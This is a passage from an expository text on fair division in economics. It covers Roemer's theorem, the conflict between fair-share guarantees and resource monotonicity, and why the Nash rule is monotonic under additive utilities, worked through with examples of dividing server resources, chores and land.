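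The economist John Roemer objected to bargaining theory because, as Ginés and Marhuenda (2000) summarise his argument in *Welfarism in Economic Domains*, different economic problems can have the same feasible set, and an axiom that seems reasonable for one may not be reasonable for another. They add that, in experiments, people's judgments of fairness depend on more than the attainable utilities. De Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, is more cautious. In his view, a welfarist solution need not be a bad one, but there is no direct argument for welfarism, and its implications for actual agreements are hard to see.

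*Welfarism and Axiomatic Bargaining Theory* (2016) shows, however, that without welfarism, Nash's axioms hardly restrict the outcome when they are restated for lotteries over a fixed list of alternatives. De Clippel recovers Nash's theorem by adding a weaker axiom, that the agreement should not depend on how the parties rank outcomes they cannot reach. Adding the same axiom recovers the Kalai–Smorodinsky theorem only if the parties may bargain over several goods.

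### Roemer's theorem

Roemer (1986), in *Equality of Resources Implies Equality of Welfare*, showed that even when rules are defined directly on goods, the only one that satisfies resource monotonicity and certain other axioms gives everyone equal utility. In Chen and Maskin's statement, the axioms are efficiency, symmetry, continuity, resource monotonicity, and what Roemer called consistency of resource allocation across dimensions, or CONRAD. Efficiency here can only mean weak efficiency, because equal utilities sometimes require waste, as the two rectangles showed.

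CONRAD concerns *personal goods*, which are useful to at most one party. Suppose a rule has divided a stock that includes some personal goods. We let each party keep the personal goods it received, count them as part of its circumstances, and treat dividing the remaining goods as a separate problem. If this problem has the same set of feasible utilities as the original one, the rule must divide the remaining goods as before.

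This compares only closely related problems, but a chain of such comparisons can connect any two problems with the same feasible utilities, so it is closer to welfarism than it appears. *Bargaining with Claims in Economic Environments* (Herrero, 1998) adapts Roemer's proof, and we can illustrate the idea with the original server and tank of fuel.

1. Suppose that each task needs both a share of the server and fuel. Any combination of task counts that the server can run, the fuel can power, so the feasible set does not change.
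2. Add a solar panel for each person, which only that person can use and which makes fuel unnecessary. The server is then the only limit, so the feasible set is still the same.
3. Whatever task counts the rule selects in this problem, Alice and Bob can reach them with the panels or without them. Roemer assumes that a rule which selects one division also selects every other division with the same utilities, so it selects both.
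4. If we set the panels aside as already handed out, fuel is useless and only the server problem remains. If we set them aside as left in storage, the problem from step 1 remains. By CONRAD, both problems must get the same task counts.

We can then repeat the argument with a personal device that makes the server unnecessary. The fuel problem must therefore get the same task counts as the problem from step 1, and so the same as the server problem, which is what welfarism requires.

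The same construction turns any enlargement of the feasible set from $S$ to $T$ into a gift of goods. We start with tasks that need two kinds of goods. The first kind would allow all of $T$, but the second allows only $S$, so the feasible set is $S$. We then add personal devices that make the second kind unnecessary, and the feasible set becomes $T$. Since the devices are goods, resource monotonicity requires that nobody lose. By welfarism, nobody may lose from any other change that enlarges $S$ to $T$ either. The rule is therefore strongly monotonic, and by Kalai's theorem it must equalize utilities.

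In the fuel example, this means Bob must still run 4 tasks after his generator wears out and Alice improves hers. Alice has to give up a third of the tank, which leaves her with one third and Bob with two thirds.

The theorem is therefore only as convincing as CONRAD. Roemer motivated CONRAD with a story in which a hidden resource, the body's endorphin level, affects how much someone enjoys eating corn. Someone who wants to equalise resources should arguably count endorphins among them. But Scanlon (1986), discussing this story in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, points out that CONRAD applies whether or not the extra goods play any such role, and whether or not the remaining goods are the same ones. The most natural reason to accept it in all these cases is that only utility matters for justice, which an advocate of equal resources would deny. De Clippel considers CONRAD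 equivalent to welfarism and probably harder to interpret.

Scanlon also questions how Roemer formulates resource monotonicity. An advocate of equal resources might want nobody's bundle to shrink when there is more to divide, with size measured by something other than utility. That seems right about equality of resources, but it does not help Bob, who loses memory as well as tasks.

The proof of Roemer's theorem also requires an unlimited supply of new goods, because each comparison introduces more of them. With one good and concave utilities, the Nash solution is efficient, symmetric, continuous and resource monotonic, but it does not equalise utilities. For a fixed list of goods, the theorem does not settle whether other rules can be resource monotonic.

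Roemer did not think the theorem vindicated equal utilities. By Scanlon's account, he concluded that a theory of justice must consider which goods people are dividing. *Justice for the symbolically inclined*, a review of his 1996 book in Times Higher Education, quotes his view that no small number of clear, appealing axioms will single out one solution.

### Better technology instead of more goods

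Chen and Maskin nevertheless derived equal utilities from three fairly simple axioms, without CONRAD. They keep the stock of goods fixed and let two parties use their shares as inputs to private production, as Alice and Bob do with the fuel. The first axiom, a version of monotonicity, requires that if neither party's technology gets worse, neither party's utility falls. They argue that without it, parties who can damage each other's production might have a reason to do so. The axiom does not apply when Bob's generator wears out, and a fifty-fifty split satisfies it. The other two axioms are efficiency and a weak form of symmetry, which requires equal utilities only when the parties have identical utility functions.

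The theorem is that only the egalitarian rule satisfies all three, provided that one party can always gain something by taking from the other. To see how the proof works, suppose that a fraction $x$ of the tank powers $6x$ tasks for Alice and $12x$ for Bob. They complete the same number of tasks, 4 each, when Alice gets two thirds of the tank. We need a third type of generator, which powers 4 tasks on a third of the tank, gains nothing from the next third, and powers $6x$ tasks on any fraction $x$ above two thirds.

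- If both have this generator, symmetry requires equal task counts. No division of the fuel allows more than 8 tasks in total, so efficiency gives them 4 each.
- Replace Alice's generator with her actual one, which is never better. By monotonicity, neither person can now run more than 4 tasks. They can still run 4 each if Alice takes two thirds of the tank, so efficiency requires exactly that.
- Replace Bob's generator with his actual one, which is never worse. Neither person can now run fewer than 4 tasks, and there is not enough fuel for either to run more without hurting the other.

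A fifty-fifty split is inefficient after Alice's generator is replaced. Bob can run his 4 tasks on a third of the tank, so a sixth of the tank is wasted on him, and Alice could use it to run a fourth task. An efficient division therefore gives that sixth to Alice. If Bob later gets a generator that could use this fuel, he can't take it back without violating monotonicity, because Alice would lose a task.

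Ginés and Marhuenda prove a similar result for any number of people who pay for public goods, such as parks, with their own money. Their axiom requires that nobody lose when some people come to value the public goods more. Combined with efficiency and symmetry, this axiom implies that everyone gets an equal share of the surplus, measured in money.

The generator in Chen and Maskin's proof has increasing returns, since it gains nothing from the middle third of the tank but something from the last. They remark that such utility functions are crucial when there is only one good. If utilities are concave and both parties always want more, a fifty-fifty split satisfies all three of Chen and Maskin's axioms. It wastes nothing, treats the parties alike, and gives each the full benefit of any improvement in their own technology. It is also resource monotonic, since half of a larger stock is more.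 With several goods, two people with different tastes can usually both do better by trading from equal shares, so an efficient rule must also divide the gains from trade.

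## Can an efficient rule guarantee fair shares and still let everyone gain from more?

When people trade from equal shares, each can at least keep the value of their own share. The *fair-share guarantee* requires a rule to do the same, leaving each party at least as well off as with an equal share of every good. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2016), in *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities*, treat the equal split as a default that every participant could insist on, and consider the requirement mild.

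*Can everyone benefit from growth?* proves that no efficient rule can satisfy both this guarantee and resource monotonicity. The theorem applies to rules that must work for a broad class of preferences, in which each person wants more of every good, likes a mixture of two equally good bundles at least as much as either one, and ranks two bundles the same way if both are doubled. Unlike Roemer's theorem, it does not require an unlimited supply of new goods or the assumption that only utilities matter.

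### A proof with the server

Two parties and two goods are enough. Each of Alice's tasks still needs 1 unit of memory and 2 of processor time, and Bob's need the reverse. Either person can run 3 tasks on half of the original server, which is 6 units of each good, so the fair-share guarantee requires at least 3 tasks each. The efficient division with 4 tasks each satisfies it.

If the processor time doubles to 24 units, half of the server is 6 units of memory and 12 of processor time, enough for Alice to run 6 tasks or Bob to run 3. Together, these tasks use all 12 units of memory, so neither person can run more unless the other runs fewer. To meet the guarantee, the rule must therefore choose exactly $(6,3)$. If the memory doubles instead, the same argument gives $(3,6)$.

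Bob runs 3 tasks on the enlarged server with more processor time, so by resource monotonicity he can run at most 3 on the original server. Alice runs 3 on the enlarged server with more memory, so she can also run at most 3 on the original. But the original server can run 4 tasks for each of them, so the rule is inefficient.

The argument resembles the earlier one with two overlapping triangles, but the fair-share guarantee replaces symmetry and scale invariance. The guarantee depends only on the utility each person can get from half of the goods, so it doesn't require comparing Alice's utility with Bob's.

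Bob's fair share is 3 tasks both before and after the gift of processor time. A fair share never shrinks when the stock grows, and a rule that splits everything equally is resource monotonic. Bob could lose the fourth task, which he gets by exchanging goods with Alice. After the gift, an equal split is already efficient, so they have nothing to gain from an exchange.

Any two of efficiency, fair shares and resource monotonicity are compatible. The equal split fails only efficiency. Moulin (2016), in *Fair Division of Manna*, points out that giving everything to whoever comes first in a fixed order is efficient and resource monotonic, though grossly unfair. Trading from equal shares, as we will see, fails only monotonicity.

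### Weaker guarantees

We could try to avoid the conflict by promising people less than an equal share. Suppose the rule guarantees each party only what it could do with 10% of the stock. Each of Alice's tasks needs 1 unit of memory and 10 of processor time, while each of Bob's needs 10 of memory and 1 of processor time. A server with 110 units of each good can run 10 tasks for Alice and 10 for Bob.

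If the processor time increases to 1,100 units, memory is the only limit. Alice's guaranteed tenth is 11 units of memory and 110 of processor time, enough for 11 tasks. That leaves Bob 99 units of memory, enough for 9.9 tasks, so under monotonicity he can complete at most 9.9 on the original server. Increasing the memory instead gives Alice the same limit, although the original server has enough for both to complete 10.

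In general, guaranteeing each person a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the stock conflicts with efficiency and resource monotonicity together if each person's tasks need more than $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ times as much of one good as of the other, and people differ in which good they need more of. Thomson reports that the conflict persists for every positive fraction. It disappears only when the fraction is zero, which allows a rule to leave someone with nothing.

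*On resource monotonicity in the fair division problem* (Maniquet and Sprumont, 2000) weakens the guarantee in another way, requiring only that when an equal split is efficient, the rule recommend it, possibly among other divisions. The server proof covers this case too, because it uses fair shares only on the two enlarged servers, where an equal split is efficient. A resource-monotonic rule cannot recommend a second division there with different task counts, since neither person may lose when the stock stays the same.

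Moulin and Thomson also replaced the guarantee with the condition that nobody gets at least as much of every good as someone else and more of some good. This condition does not depend on preferences, but no efficient and resource-monotonic rule satisfies it for the whole class. The server example is not enough to prove this, because a rule can meet the condition there. If Alice and Bob always run equal numbers of tasks, and any spare processor time goes to Alice and any spare memory to Bob, Alice always has more processor time and Bob more memory. The proof therefore needs people with other tastes. The result also rules out efficient, resource-monotonic rules under which nobody prefers someone else's share, since anyone who always wants more would envy a person with more of everything.

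Geanakoplos and Nalebuff (1988), in *On a Fundamental Conflict Between Equity and Efficiency*, weakened monotonicity instead. In Thomson's account, they asked only that nobody end up with less of every good when the stock grows, which is close to what Scanlon thought an advocate of equal resources might want. Using examples with more than two people, they found that even this weaker condition is incompatible with efficiency and the absence of envy. Moulin later showed that it is also incompatible with efficiency and a guaranteed positive fraction of the stock, however small.

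All of these proofs rely on goods that are close to perfect complements. Thomson adds that the smaller the guaranteed fraction, the closer to perfect complements the goods have to be. They don't have to be perfect complements, though. In the server proof, monotonicity allows 3 tasks where 4 are possible, so the contradiction would still hold if Alice and Bob could substitute a little of one good for the other.

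### Why trading from equal shares fails

A natural way to meet the guarantee is to give each party an equal share of every good and let them trade at prices that balance supply and demand. The result, called a competitive equilibrium with equal incomes, is efficient, and nobody does worse than with an equal share, because nobody has to trade.

On the original server, Alice and Bob each start with 6 units of memory and 6 of processor time. The two goods have the same price. Bob needs memory more than processor time, so he sells 2 units of processor time for 2 of memory, and each of them can then run 4 tasks. If more processor time arrives, they again split it equally, but its price falls:

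| Processor time | Price of one unit, in memory | Value of each person's half, in memory | Tasks (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 | $(4, 4)$ |
| 13 | 0.47 | 9.1 | $(4.67, 3.67)$ |
| 14 | 0.18 | 7.3 | $(5.33, 3.33)$ |
| 15 | 0 | 6 | $(6, 3)$ |

With 15 units of processor time in total, Bob owns 7.5 units instead of 6, but he can no longer trade them for any memory. He has only his original 6 units of memory, enough for 3 tasks. Alice buys processor time, so the lower price helps her. Increasing the supply of a good can hurt its sellers, even if they receive an equal share of the increase.

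Bob also ends up with less of both goods. His memory use falls from 8 units to 6, and his processor time from 4 to 3. So the market division violates even Geanakoplos and Nalebuff's weaker form of monotonicity.

Thomson mentions a more extreme case, which Aumann and Peleg found in 1974. Each person owns particular goods, and one person ends up worse off after trading because their own holdings have grown. But in equal-share market division, price changes never outweigh the benefit of a larger stock for some preferences, including additive utilities.

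### Egalitarian equivalence

Efficient rules can be resource monotonic if they do not guarantee fair shares. One family of such rules uses Pazner and Schmeidler's idea of *egalitarian equivalence*. Each rule in the family has a fixed reference bundle $r$ that contains some of every good. The rule picks an efficient division in which, for some number $\lambda$, every party is indifferent between its own share and the bundle $\lambda r$.

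Suppose the reference bundle is one unit of memory and one of processor time. With 8 units of each, either Alice or Bob could run 4 tasks, so on the original server the rule gives them 4 tasks each, with $\lambda = 8$. Two bundles of this size would require 16 units of each good, which is more than the server has, but nobody receives these bundles. The rule uses them only to measure how well off each person is.

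This rule is the egalitarian solution with each party's utility measured by $\lambda$, so nobody loses when the stock grows. Thomson points out that under this rule any change in the stock, even more of one good and less of another, moves all parties' utilities in the same direction.

The rule is efficient if everyone always wants more of every good. It doesn't require a common scale for utilities, because it uses only each party's own ranking of bundles. But someone has to choose the reference bundle, just as someone has to choose the fixed benchmarks. A reference bundle with twice as much processor time as memory gives the same task counts as the benchmarks $(12,6)$, so Bob gets only 2.4 tasks on the original server, less than his fair share of 3.

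With a reference bundle of equal amounts of both goods, the rule satisfies the guarantee on the original server but not after the gift of processor time. It still gives Alice 4 tasks, although half of the enlarged server would be enough for 6.

We can restore the guarantee by using the current stock as the reference bundle. An equal split among $n$ parties then gives everyone exactly $1/n$ of the reference bundle, so an efficient rule can always reach a $\lambda$ of at least $1/n$. However, the reference bundle now changes with the stock. In the server example, the rule gives each person the same fraction of what they could do with the whole stock, as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does, so Bob again loses a task after the gift.

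| Rule | Original server | More processor time (24) | More memory (24) | Requirement it violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, no trade | $(3,3)$ | $(6,3)$ | $(3,6)$ | Efficiency |
| Market division from equal shares | $(4,4)$ | $(6,3)$ | $(3,6)$ | Resource monotonicity |
| Reference bundle fixed at equal amounts | $(4,4)$ | $(4,4)$ | $(4,4)$ | Fair-share guarantee |
| Reference bundle equal to the stock | $(4,4)$ | $(6,3)$ | $(3,6)$ | Resource monotonicity |

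Using the stock as the reference bundle can hurt someone even when the goods are not complements. Bogomolnaia and colleagues give an example with three people and additive utilities. There is one unit of each good, and the entries are the values of a whole unit:

| | Good a | Good b | Good c | Good d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Person 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

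With only the first three goods, each person gets their favourite, which is worth three fifths of the whole stock to them. When good d is added, persons 2 and 3 could split it, since person 1 has no use for it. Each would then have a value of 5 instead of 3. But the whole stock is now worth 9 to each of them, so their fraction would fall from $\tfrac35$ to $\tfrac59$ while person 1's stayed at $\tfrac35$. To equalize the fractions, the rule takes about 7% of good a from person 1 and gives it to the other two, even though only they gained from the new good.

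Parties could use today's stock as the reference bundle and keep it fixed. Everyone would start with at least a fair share, and nobody would lose from later additions. But if the additions suit one party's tastes, as extra processor time suits Alice's, that party may eventually do worse than with an equal share of the new stock.

Moulin dismisses rules with a fixed reference bundle because they can violate the fair-share guarantee and leave people envious, and because the choice of bundle is arbitrary. Egalitarian equivalence can even give one person less of a good than another person gets, and no more of any other good. In an example based on Moulin's, four people divide 4 units each of goods X and Y, and their utilities are $5x+y$, $3x+2y$, $2x+3y$ and $x+5y$. With equal amounts of X and Y in the reference bundle, the first person gets about 1.67 units of X and the second about 2.33, and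 neither gets any Y. The first person gets less X because a unit of X, relative to the reference bundle, is worth more to them than to the second person. Market division would give each of these two people 2 units of X.

### Land and other uneven goods

A similar choice arises when people divide a single object whose parts differ, such as a strip of land. In the best-known method, one person cuts it into two pieces of equal value to them and the other chooses. Suppose Alice values every kilometre of a 10-kilometre road equally, and Bob values only the stretch between kilometres 5 and 6. Alice cuts at kilometre 5, and Bob takes the piece with the whole stretch. If the road becomes a kilometre longer at the far end, Alice cuts at 5.5 and Bob gets only half of the stretch he values.

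*Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting* (2017) shows that all methods based on cutting and choosing violate resource monotonicity. If each person must receive one connected piece, no efficient rule that guarantees fair shares is resource monotonic. Giving everyone the same fraction of their value for the whole guarantees fair shares but is not monotonic, while giving everyone the same absolute value is monotonic but does not guarantee fair shares. When people may receive several separate pieces, some efficient rules satisfy both requirements, because the value of one piece does not depend on who owns the piece next to it.

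### Paying for the difference

If the parties can pay each other, Alice could compensate Bob for his lost task. Moulin (1992), in *An Application of the Shapley Value to Fair Division with Money*, studies this case, assuming that a dollar is worth the same to everyone regardless of what else they have. He finds that money alone does not remove the conflict, but that the conflict disappears if the goods are close enough substitutes.

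His rule uses the Shapley value, a method for dividing what a group produces together. For each group of parties, we work out the most value they could get from the whole stock if nobody else had a claim to it. We then imagine the parties arriving one at a time, and we credit each with the value it adds to the group already present. A party's Shapley value is the average of these credits over all orders of arrival. The parties use the goods in the most valuable way and make payments so that each ends up with its Shapley value.

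Let each task be worth \$1. On the original server, either person alone could earn \$6, and together they could earn \$8. Each therefore gets a credit of \$6 for arriving first and \$2 for arriving second, an average of \$4. After the gift of processor time, Alice alone could earn \$12, Bob alone \$6, and both together \$12. Bob's credit is now \$6 if he arrives first and nothing if he arrives second, an average of \$3. Alice runs all 12 tasks and pays him that \$3, which is \$1 less than he got before the gift.

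Write $v_A$ and $v_B$ for what each could earn alone and $v_{AB}$ for what they could earn together. Bob gets

$$\tfrac12\big(v_B + v_{AB} - v_A\big).$$

Since $v_B$ cannot fall when the stock grows, Bob can lose only if $v_A$ rises by more than $v_{AB}$. This happened on the server, where the gift added \$6 to what Alice could earn alone but only \$4 to what they could earn together. Processor time is worth more to her when she has all of the memory than when she shares it.

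If the goods are substitutes instead, an extra good adds less for Alice the more she already has. It is therefore worth at least as much to her when she shares the old stock with Bob as when she has all of it. Since they can always give the extra good to her, $v_{AB}$ rises by at least as much as $v_A$, and Bob cannot lose.

Suppose Alice and Bob own one painting, worth \$10 to her and \$6 to him, and neither wants a second one. Alice takes it and pays Bob \$3, so their gains are \$7 and \$3. If they get another identical painting, each takes one, and their gains rise to \$10 and \$6.

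Moulin shows that with enough substitutability, this rule satisfies the fair-share guarantee and resource monotonicity for any number of parties. The rule also ensures that no group gets more than it could earn with the whole stock, and that a new arrival affects everyone already present in the same direction.

Ruling out envy is harder. Alkan (1994), in *Monotonicity and envyfree assignments*, considers people who each receive at most one indivisible object and some money. For any number of people and objects, he finds an efficient, envy-free starting division. Whichever desirable object is then added, the group can move to another efficient, envy-free division without making anyone worse off. But if there are at least as many people as objects, only one assignment of values has this property. From any other envy-free starting point, there is some object whose addition would make at least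 one person worse off under every efficient, envy-free division.

### Dividing burdens

The conflict is worse when people divide chores or other burdens. Resource monotonicity then requires that nobody be worse off when there is less to do, and the fair-share guarantee requires that nobody be worse off than with an equal share of every chore. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017), in *Competitive division of a mixed manna*, prove that no efficient rule that determines everyone's utility can satisfy both, even if utilities are additive, so that no tasks are complementary.

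Suppose Alice and Bob have to do 9 hours of cleaning and 9 hours of cooking. Alice loses 1 unit of utility for each hour she cleans and 4 for each hour she cooks. Bob loses 4 for each hour he cleans and 1 for each hour he cooks. If Alice does all the cleaning and Bob all the cooking, each loses 9 units. Under any efficient rule, at least one of them must therefore lose 9 or less, since otherwise this division would be better for both. Suppose that person is Alice.

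Now the cleaning shrinks from 9 hours to 1. Half of the remaining work would cost Bob 2 for the cleaning and 4.5 for the cooking, a total of 6.5. The fair-share guarantee caps his cost at that total, so he does at most 6.5 hours of cooking. Alice has to do the other 2.5 hours, which cost her 10. Her cost was 9 or less before, so she is worse off even though there is much less work. If Bob was the one with a cost of 9 or less, shrinking the cooking instead hurts him in the same way.

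Alice could offer to clean in exchange for Bob's cooking. Once there is hardly any cleaning left, he can insist that she share the cooking, which is the chore she dislikes most, so she is worse off than if the house had stayed dirty.

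## For which preferences does the Nash rule let everyone gain?

Additive utilities resolve the conflict for goods but not for chores. The Nash rule maximises the product of the parties' utilities. If goods are divisible and the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its parts, the rule is efficient, guarantees fair shares and is resource monotonic. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove this for any number of parties and goods. They report that it also holds for mixtures of goods and chores, as long as some division gives everyone positive utility.

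Additivity is a strong assumption, but fair-division websites make it. On Spliddit, each heir distributes 1,000 points over the family heirlooms, and the site treats the points as additive utilities. Asking people how the objects complement each other would be difficult with six objects and infeasible with ten.

Suppose party 1 values good A at 2 per unit and good B at 1, and party 2 values A at 1 and B at 2. There is one unit of B, and the stock of A grows:

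| Units of A | Party 1 gets | Party 2 gets | Utilities | Price of A | Price of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 A | 1 B | $(2, 2)$ | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 A | 1 B | $(4, 2)$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.5 A | 0.5 A, 1 B | $(5, 2.5)$ | 0.4 | 0.8 |

With two units of A, moving an amount $x$ of it to party 2 would change the product to $(4-2x)(2+x) = 8 - 2x^2$, so party 1 keeps both units. With three units, the product is $12 + 2x - 2x^2$, which is largest at $x = \tfrac12$.

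Nobody loses, but party 2 gains nothing from the second unit of A. From that unit on, party 2 gets exactly its fair share, which is the value it places on half of the stock: 2 with two units of A and 2.5 with three. Party 1 gets all the benefit of exchanging goods.

### Why prices never rise

The prices in the table are those of market division from equal shares, with everyone's income set to 1. With additive utilities, the Nash rule and this market select the same divisions, a result that goes back to Eisenberg and Gale (1959).

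Bei, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation*, explain the connection in terms of percentage gains. Let $u_{ia}$ be party $i$'s value for a unit of good $a$, and $U_i$ its total utility. A little more of good $a$ raises $U_i$, and with it the product, in proportion to $u_{ia}/U_i$. The Nash rule therefore gives each good to a party for which this ratio is highest. Let the highest ratio be the price:

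$$p_a = \max_i \frac{u_{ia}}{U_i}.$$

Party $i$ pays $u_{ia}/U_i$ for each unit of good $a$ it receives, so its payments add up to $U_i/U_i = 1$, which is its income. Every good it holds gives it $U_i$ of utility per unit of money, and no good gives it more, so no party can do better by trading.

In *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting*, Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2015) use these prices to show that nobody loses when the stock grows. Count any extra units as a new good, and suppose that some of the old goods become more expensive. These goods were a better bargain before, when they were cheaper and the other old goods cost at least as much as they do now. So if $k$ people buy them now, all $k$ previously spent their whole income on them, and the goods cost at least $k$ in total then. The same $k$ people now buy all of them with a total income of $k$, so the goods now cost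 at most $k$, which contradicts the assumption that their prices rose.

Since no old good becomes more expensive, everyone can still afford their old bundle. Whatever they buy instead must be at least as good.

It is not enough for this argument that the Nash rule and the market coincide. They also coincide for perfect complements, where more of one good can raise the price of another. When Alice and Bob get more processor time, the price of memory doubles from $\tfrac1{12}$ to $\tfrac16$ of a person's income, so Bob can afford fewer tasks.

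### Gross substitutes

Additive utilities are a special case of *gross substitutes*, meaning that raising the price of one good never reduces anyone's demand for another. If this condition holds and everyone spends their whole income, market division from equal incomes is resource monotonic.

To see why, suppose the stock grows and some goods become more expensive. We can form an intermediate price list by assigning each good the higher of its old and new prices.

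- Compared with the old prices, only the goods in question cost more. Demand for the other goods does not fall, so people spend at least as much on those as before. Spending on the goods in question therefore cannot exceed its old level.
- Compared with the new prices, only the other goods cost more. People therefore demand at least the entire current stock of the goods in question. That stock is no smaller than before and its price is higher, so spending on these goods must exceed its old level.

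These conclusions contradict each other, so no price can rise.

Goods can satisfy the condition even when they are quite useful together. Suppose Alice's utility is $r^{1/3}c^{2/3}$ and Bob's is $r^{2/3}c^{1/3}$, where $r$ is memory and $c$ is processor time. Each of them needs some of both goods. Alice always spends a third of her income on memory and two thirds on processor time, and Bob does the reverse. With 12 units of each good, Alice gets 4 of memory and 8 of processor time, and Bob gets the rest, just as they do when the goods are perfect complements. If the processor time doubles, their shares of each good stay the same. Alice's processor time rises from 8 units to 16 and Bob's from 4 to 8, while their memory is unchanged.

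The argument is about the market, so it applies to the Nash rule only when the two give the same result. They do when doubling a bundle doubles its utility, as in this example. *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024) points out that they can differ for other utilities, and that the Nash rule may then leave some people envious, which the market never does.

### What fair shares add

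The Nash rule is not the only monotonic rule for additive utilities. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai consider the division of land or broadcasting time, where the value of a region is the sum of the values of its parts and people may receive several separate pieces. They study rules that maximise

$$\sum_i w(U_i)$$

for some increasing function $w$. The choice $w(U) = U$ maximises the sum of utilities, and $w(U) = \log U$ gives the Nash rule. If the utilities have fixed units, such a rule is resource monotonic exactly when $w$ is concave.

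Suppose that after an addition Bob is worse off, Alice is better off, and Alice holds a strip of land that used to be Bob's. The old division gave Bob the strip because it contributed most to the total there. Now that Bob is poorer and Alice richer, a concave $w$ makes the strip's contribution with Bob even larger relative to its contribution with Alice, so returning some of it to him cannot lower the total. We can keep returning land until nobody is worse off than before the addition.

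The argument requires additivity, because the strip must be worth the same to each person whatever else they own. When utilities are additive, even a rule that maximises their sum hurts nobody when land is added. It gives each plot to whoever values it most, and new land does not change who that is.

Requiring fair shares eliminates every rule in this family except Nash's. Suppose a single uniform plot is worth $2a$ to Alice and $2b$ to Bob. Fair shares require an equal split, which gives them utilities of $a$ and $b$. For this to maximise the sum, moving a little land either way must make no difference, so

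$$a\,w'(a) = b\,w'(b).$$

This has to hold for all $a$ and $b$, which is possible only if $w$ is a logarithm.

One might instead normalise utilities, so that the whole stock is always worth 1 to each person, and then maximise the sum of $w$. Many functions then guarantee fair shares, but Segal-Halevi and Sziklai prove that among rules that determine everyone's utility, only the Nash rule is also monotonic. When new land arrives that Bob values but does not receive, normalisation lowers his utility for everything he already has. This changes how the rule divides the old land between him and Alice, unless $w$ is a logarithm, in which case units do not matter. Their proof uses examples with arbitrarily many people, and they leave open which rules satisfy both requirements when the number of people is limited.

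| Rule for additive utilities | Guarantees fair shares | Resource monotonic |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum, fixed units | No | Yes |
| Largest sum, normalised | No | No |
| Lexicographic egalitarian, fixed units | No | Yes |
| Lexicographic egalitarian, normalised | Yes | No |
| Nash | Yes | Yes |

The lexicographic egalitarian rule can give someone less than a fair share, as in an example from Segal-Halevi and Sziklai. Alice and Bob each value the first plot at 12 and the second at 0, while Carl values them at 21 and 9. The rule splits the first plot between Alice and Bob and gives Carl the second. The utilities are $(6, 6, 9)$, which leaves Carl below his fair share of 10. The Nash rule also gives him 1/21 of the first plot, which brings him to exactly 10.

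### Why the ranking reverses

When bargaining problems are described only as sets of utilities, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is more monotonic than the Nash solution. In the 1975 example, it protected party 2 and the Nash solution did not. For additive goods, the Nash solution is more monotonic. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution equalises normalised utilities, which can hurt someone when there are three or more parties. In the earlier example, person 1 loses about 7% of good a after good d arrives.

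In that example, the Nash rule keeps person 1's share the same and splits good d between persons 2 and 3, so nobody loses. The prices of goods b and c fall from 1 to 0.6, good d costs 0.8, and good a still costs 1.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution's advantage applies only to enlargements that leave the ideal point unchanged. With additive utilities, any new good that somebody values moves the ideal point, so the advantage disappears. But the solution is still sensitive to the ideal point, which can make someone worse off when a good is added.

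The Nash rule does not use the value of the whole stock. Bogomolnaia and colleagues show that the division stays the same if someone lowers their stated value for a good they do not receive, a property they call *independence of lost bids*. This property resembles independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axiom that critics blamed for people's losses under the Nash solution. For additive goods, it helps to explain why the rule does not leave person 1 worse off when good d is added.

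This does not make the Nash rule better in every respect. Suppose three people each want a different single good, and a fourth values all three goods equally. The Nash rule gives each of the first three people three quarters of their good, and the fourth person gets a quarter of everything, which is only a fair share. Equalising normalised utilities would give all four people half of the value they place on the whole stock. Bogomolnaia and colleagues think this is too generous to the fourth person, who would get more than an equal share of every good. But one could also say that the Nash rule does not reward this person for being easy to please. With only two parties, equalising normalised utilities is monotonic too, so the case for the Nash rule is weaker.

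### Connected pieces

The result for land depends on people being able to use separate pieces. To prove that efficiency, fair shares and monotonicity conflict when everyone needs a single connected piece, *Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting* uses a row of four plots to which a fifth is added:

| | Plot 1 | Plot 2 | Plot 3 | Plot 4 | New plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
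| Alice | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Bob | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

With four plots, any efficient rule that guarantees fair shares gives Alice plot 1 and Bob the rest, for utilities of 6 and 8. With the new plot, the whole row is worth 14 to Alice, so she needs a connected piece worth at least 7. If she starts from the left, she needs plots 1 to 3, which leaves Bob with 2, less than his fair share of 4. So she must take plot 4 and the new plot, and Bob gets at most 6, down from 8. If she could use separate pieces, she would add the new plot to plot 1.

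When each party must receive a connected piece, the Nash rule does not even guarantee fair shares. Suppose there are six plots in a row. Alice values each at 2, while Bob values the middle two at 4 each and the others at 1 each. Fair shares require three plots each, which gives utilities of $(6,6)$ and a product of 36. But if Alice gets only two plots at one end and Bob gets the other four, the utilities are $(4,10)$ and the product is 40. The earlier proof that the Nash solution gives each of $n$ parties at least $1/n$ of its maximum relied on a convex feasible set. The feasible set here is not convex, because mixing two connected divisions does not in general give another connected division.

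For two people, a version of cutting and choosing is monotonic if new land is always added at the right-hand end. Each person marks the point that divides the land into two pieces they value equally. The land is cut at the mark further to the right, and the person who made the other mark gets the left piece. On the 10-kilometre road where Bob values only the stretch between kilometres 5 and 6, Alice marks 5 and Bob marks 5.5, so Bob gets the right-hand piece, with half of his stretch. If the road grows by a kilometre, Alice's mark also moves to 5.5, and Bob still gets half. He does not lose, but only because this method never gives him the whole stretch, which he could get when Alice did the cutting.

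### Items that cannot be split

Additivity is not enough when the goods are indivisible. Suppose Alice and Bob divide a lamp and a desk, and then a bicycle arrives:

| | Lamp | Desk | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 5 | 4 |

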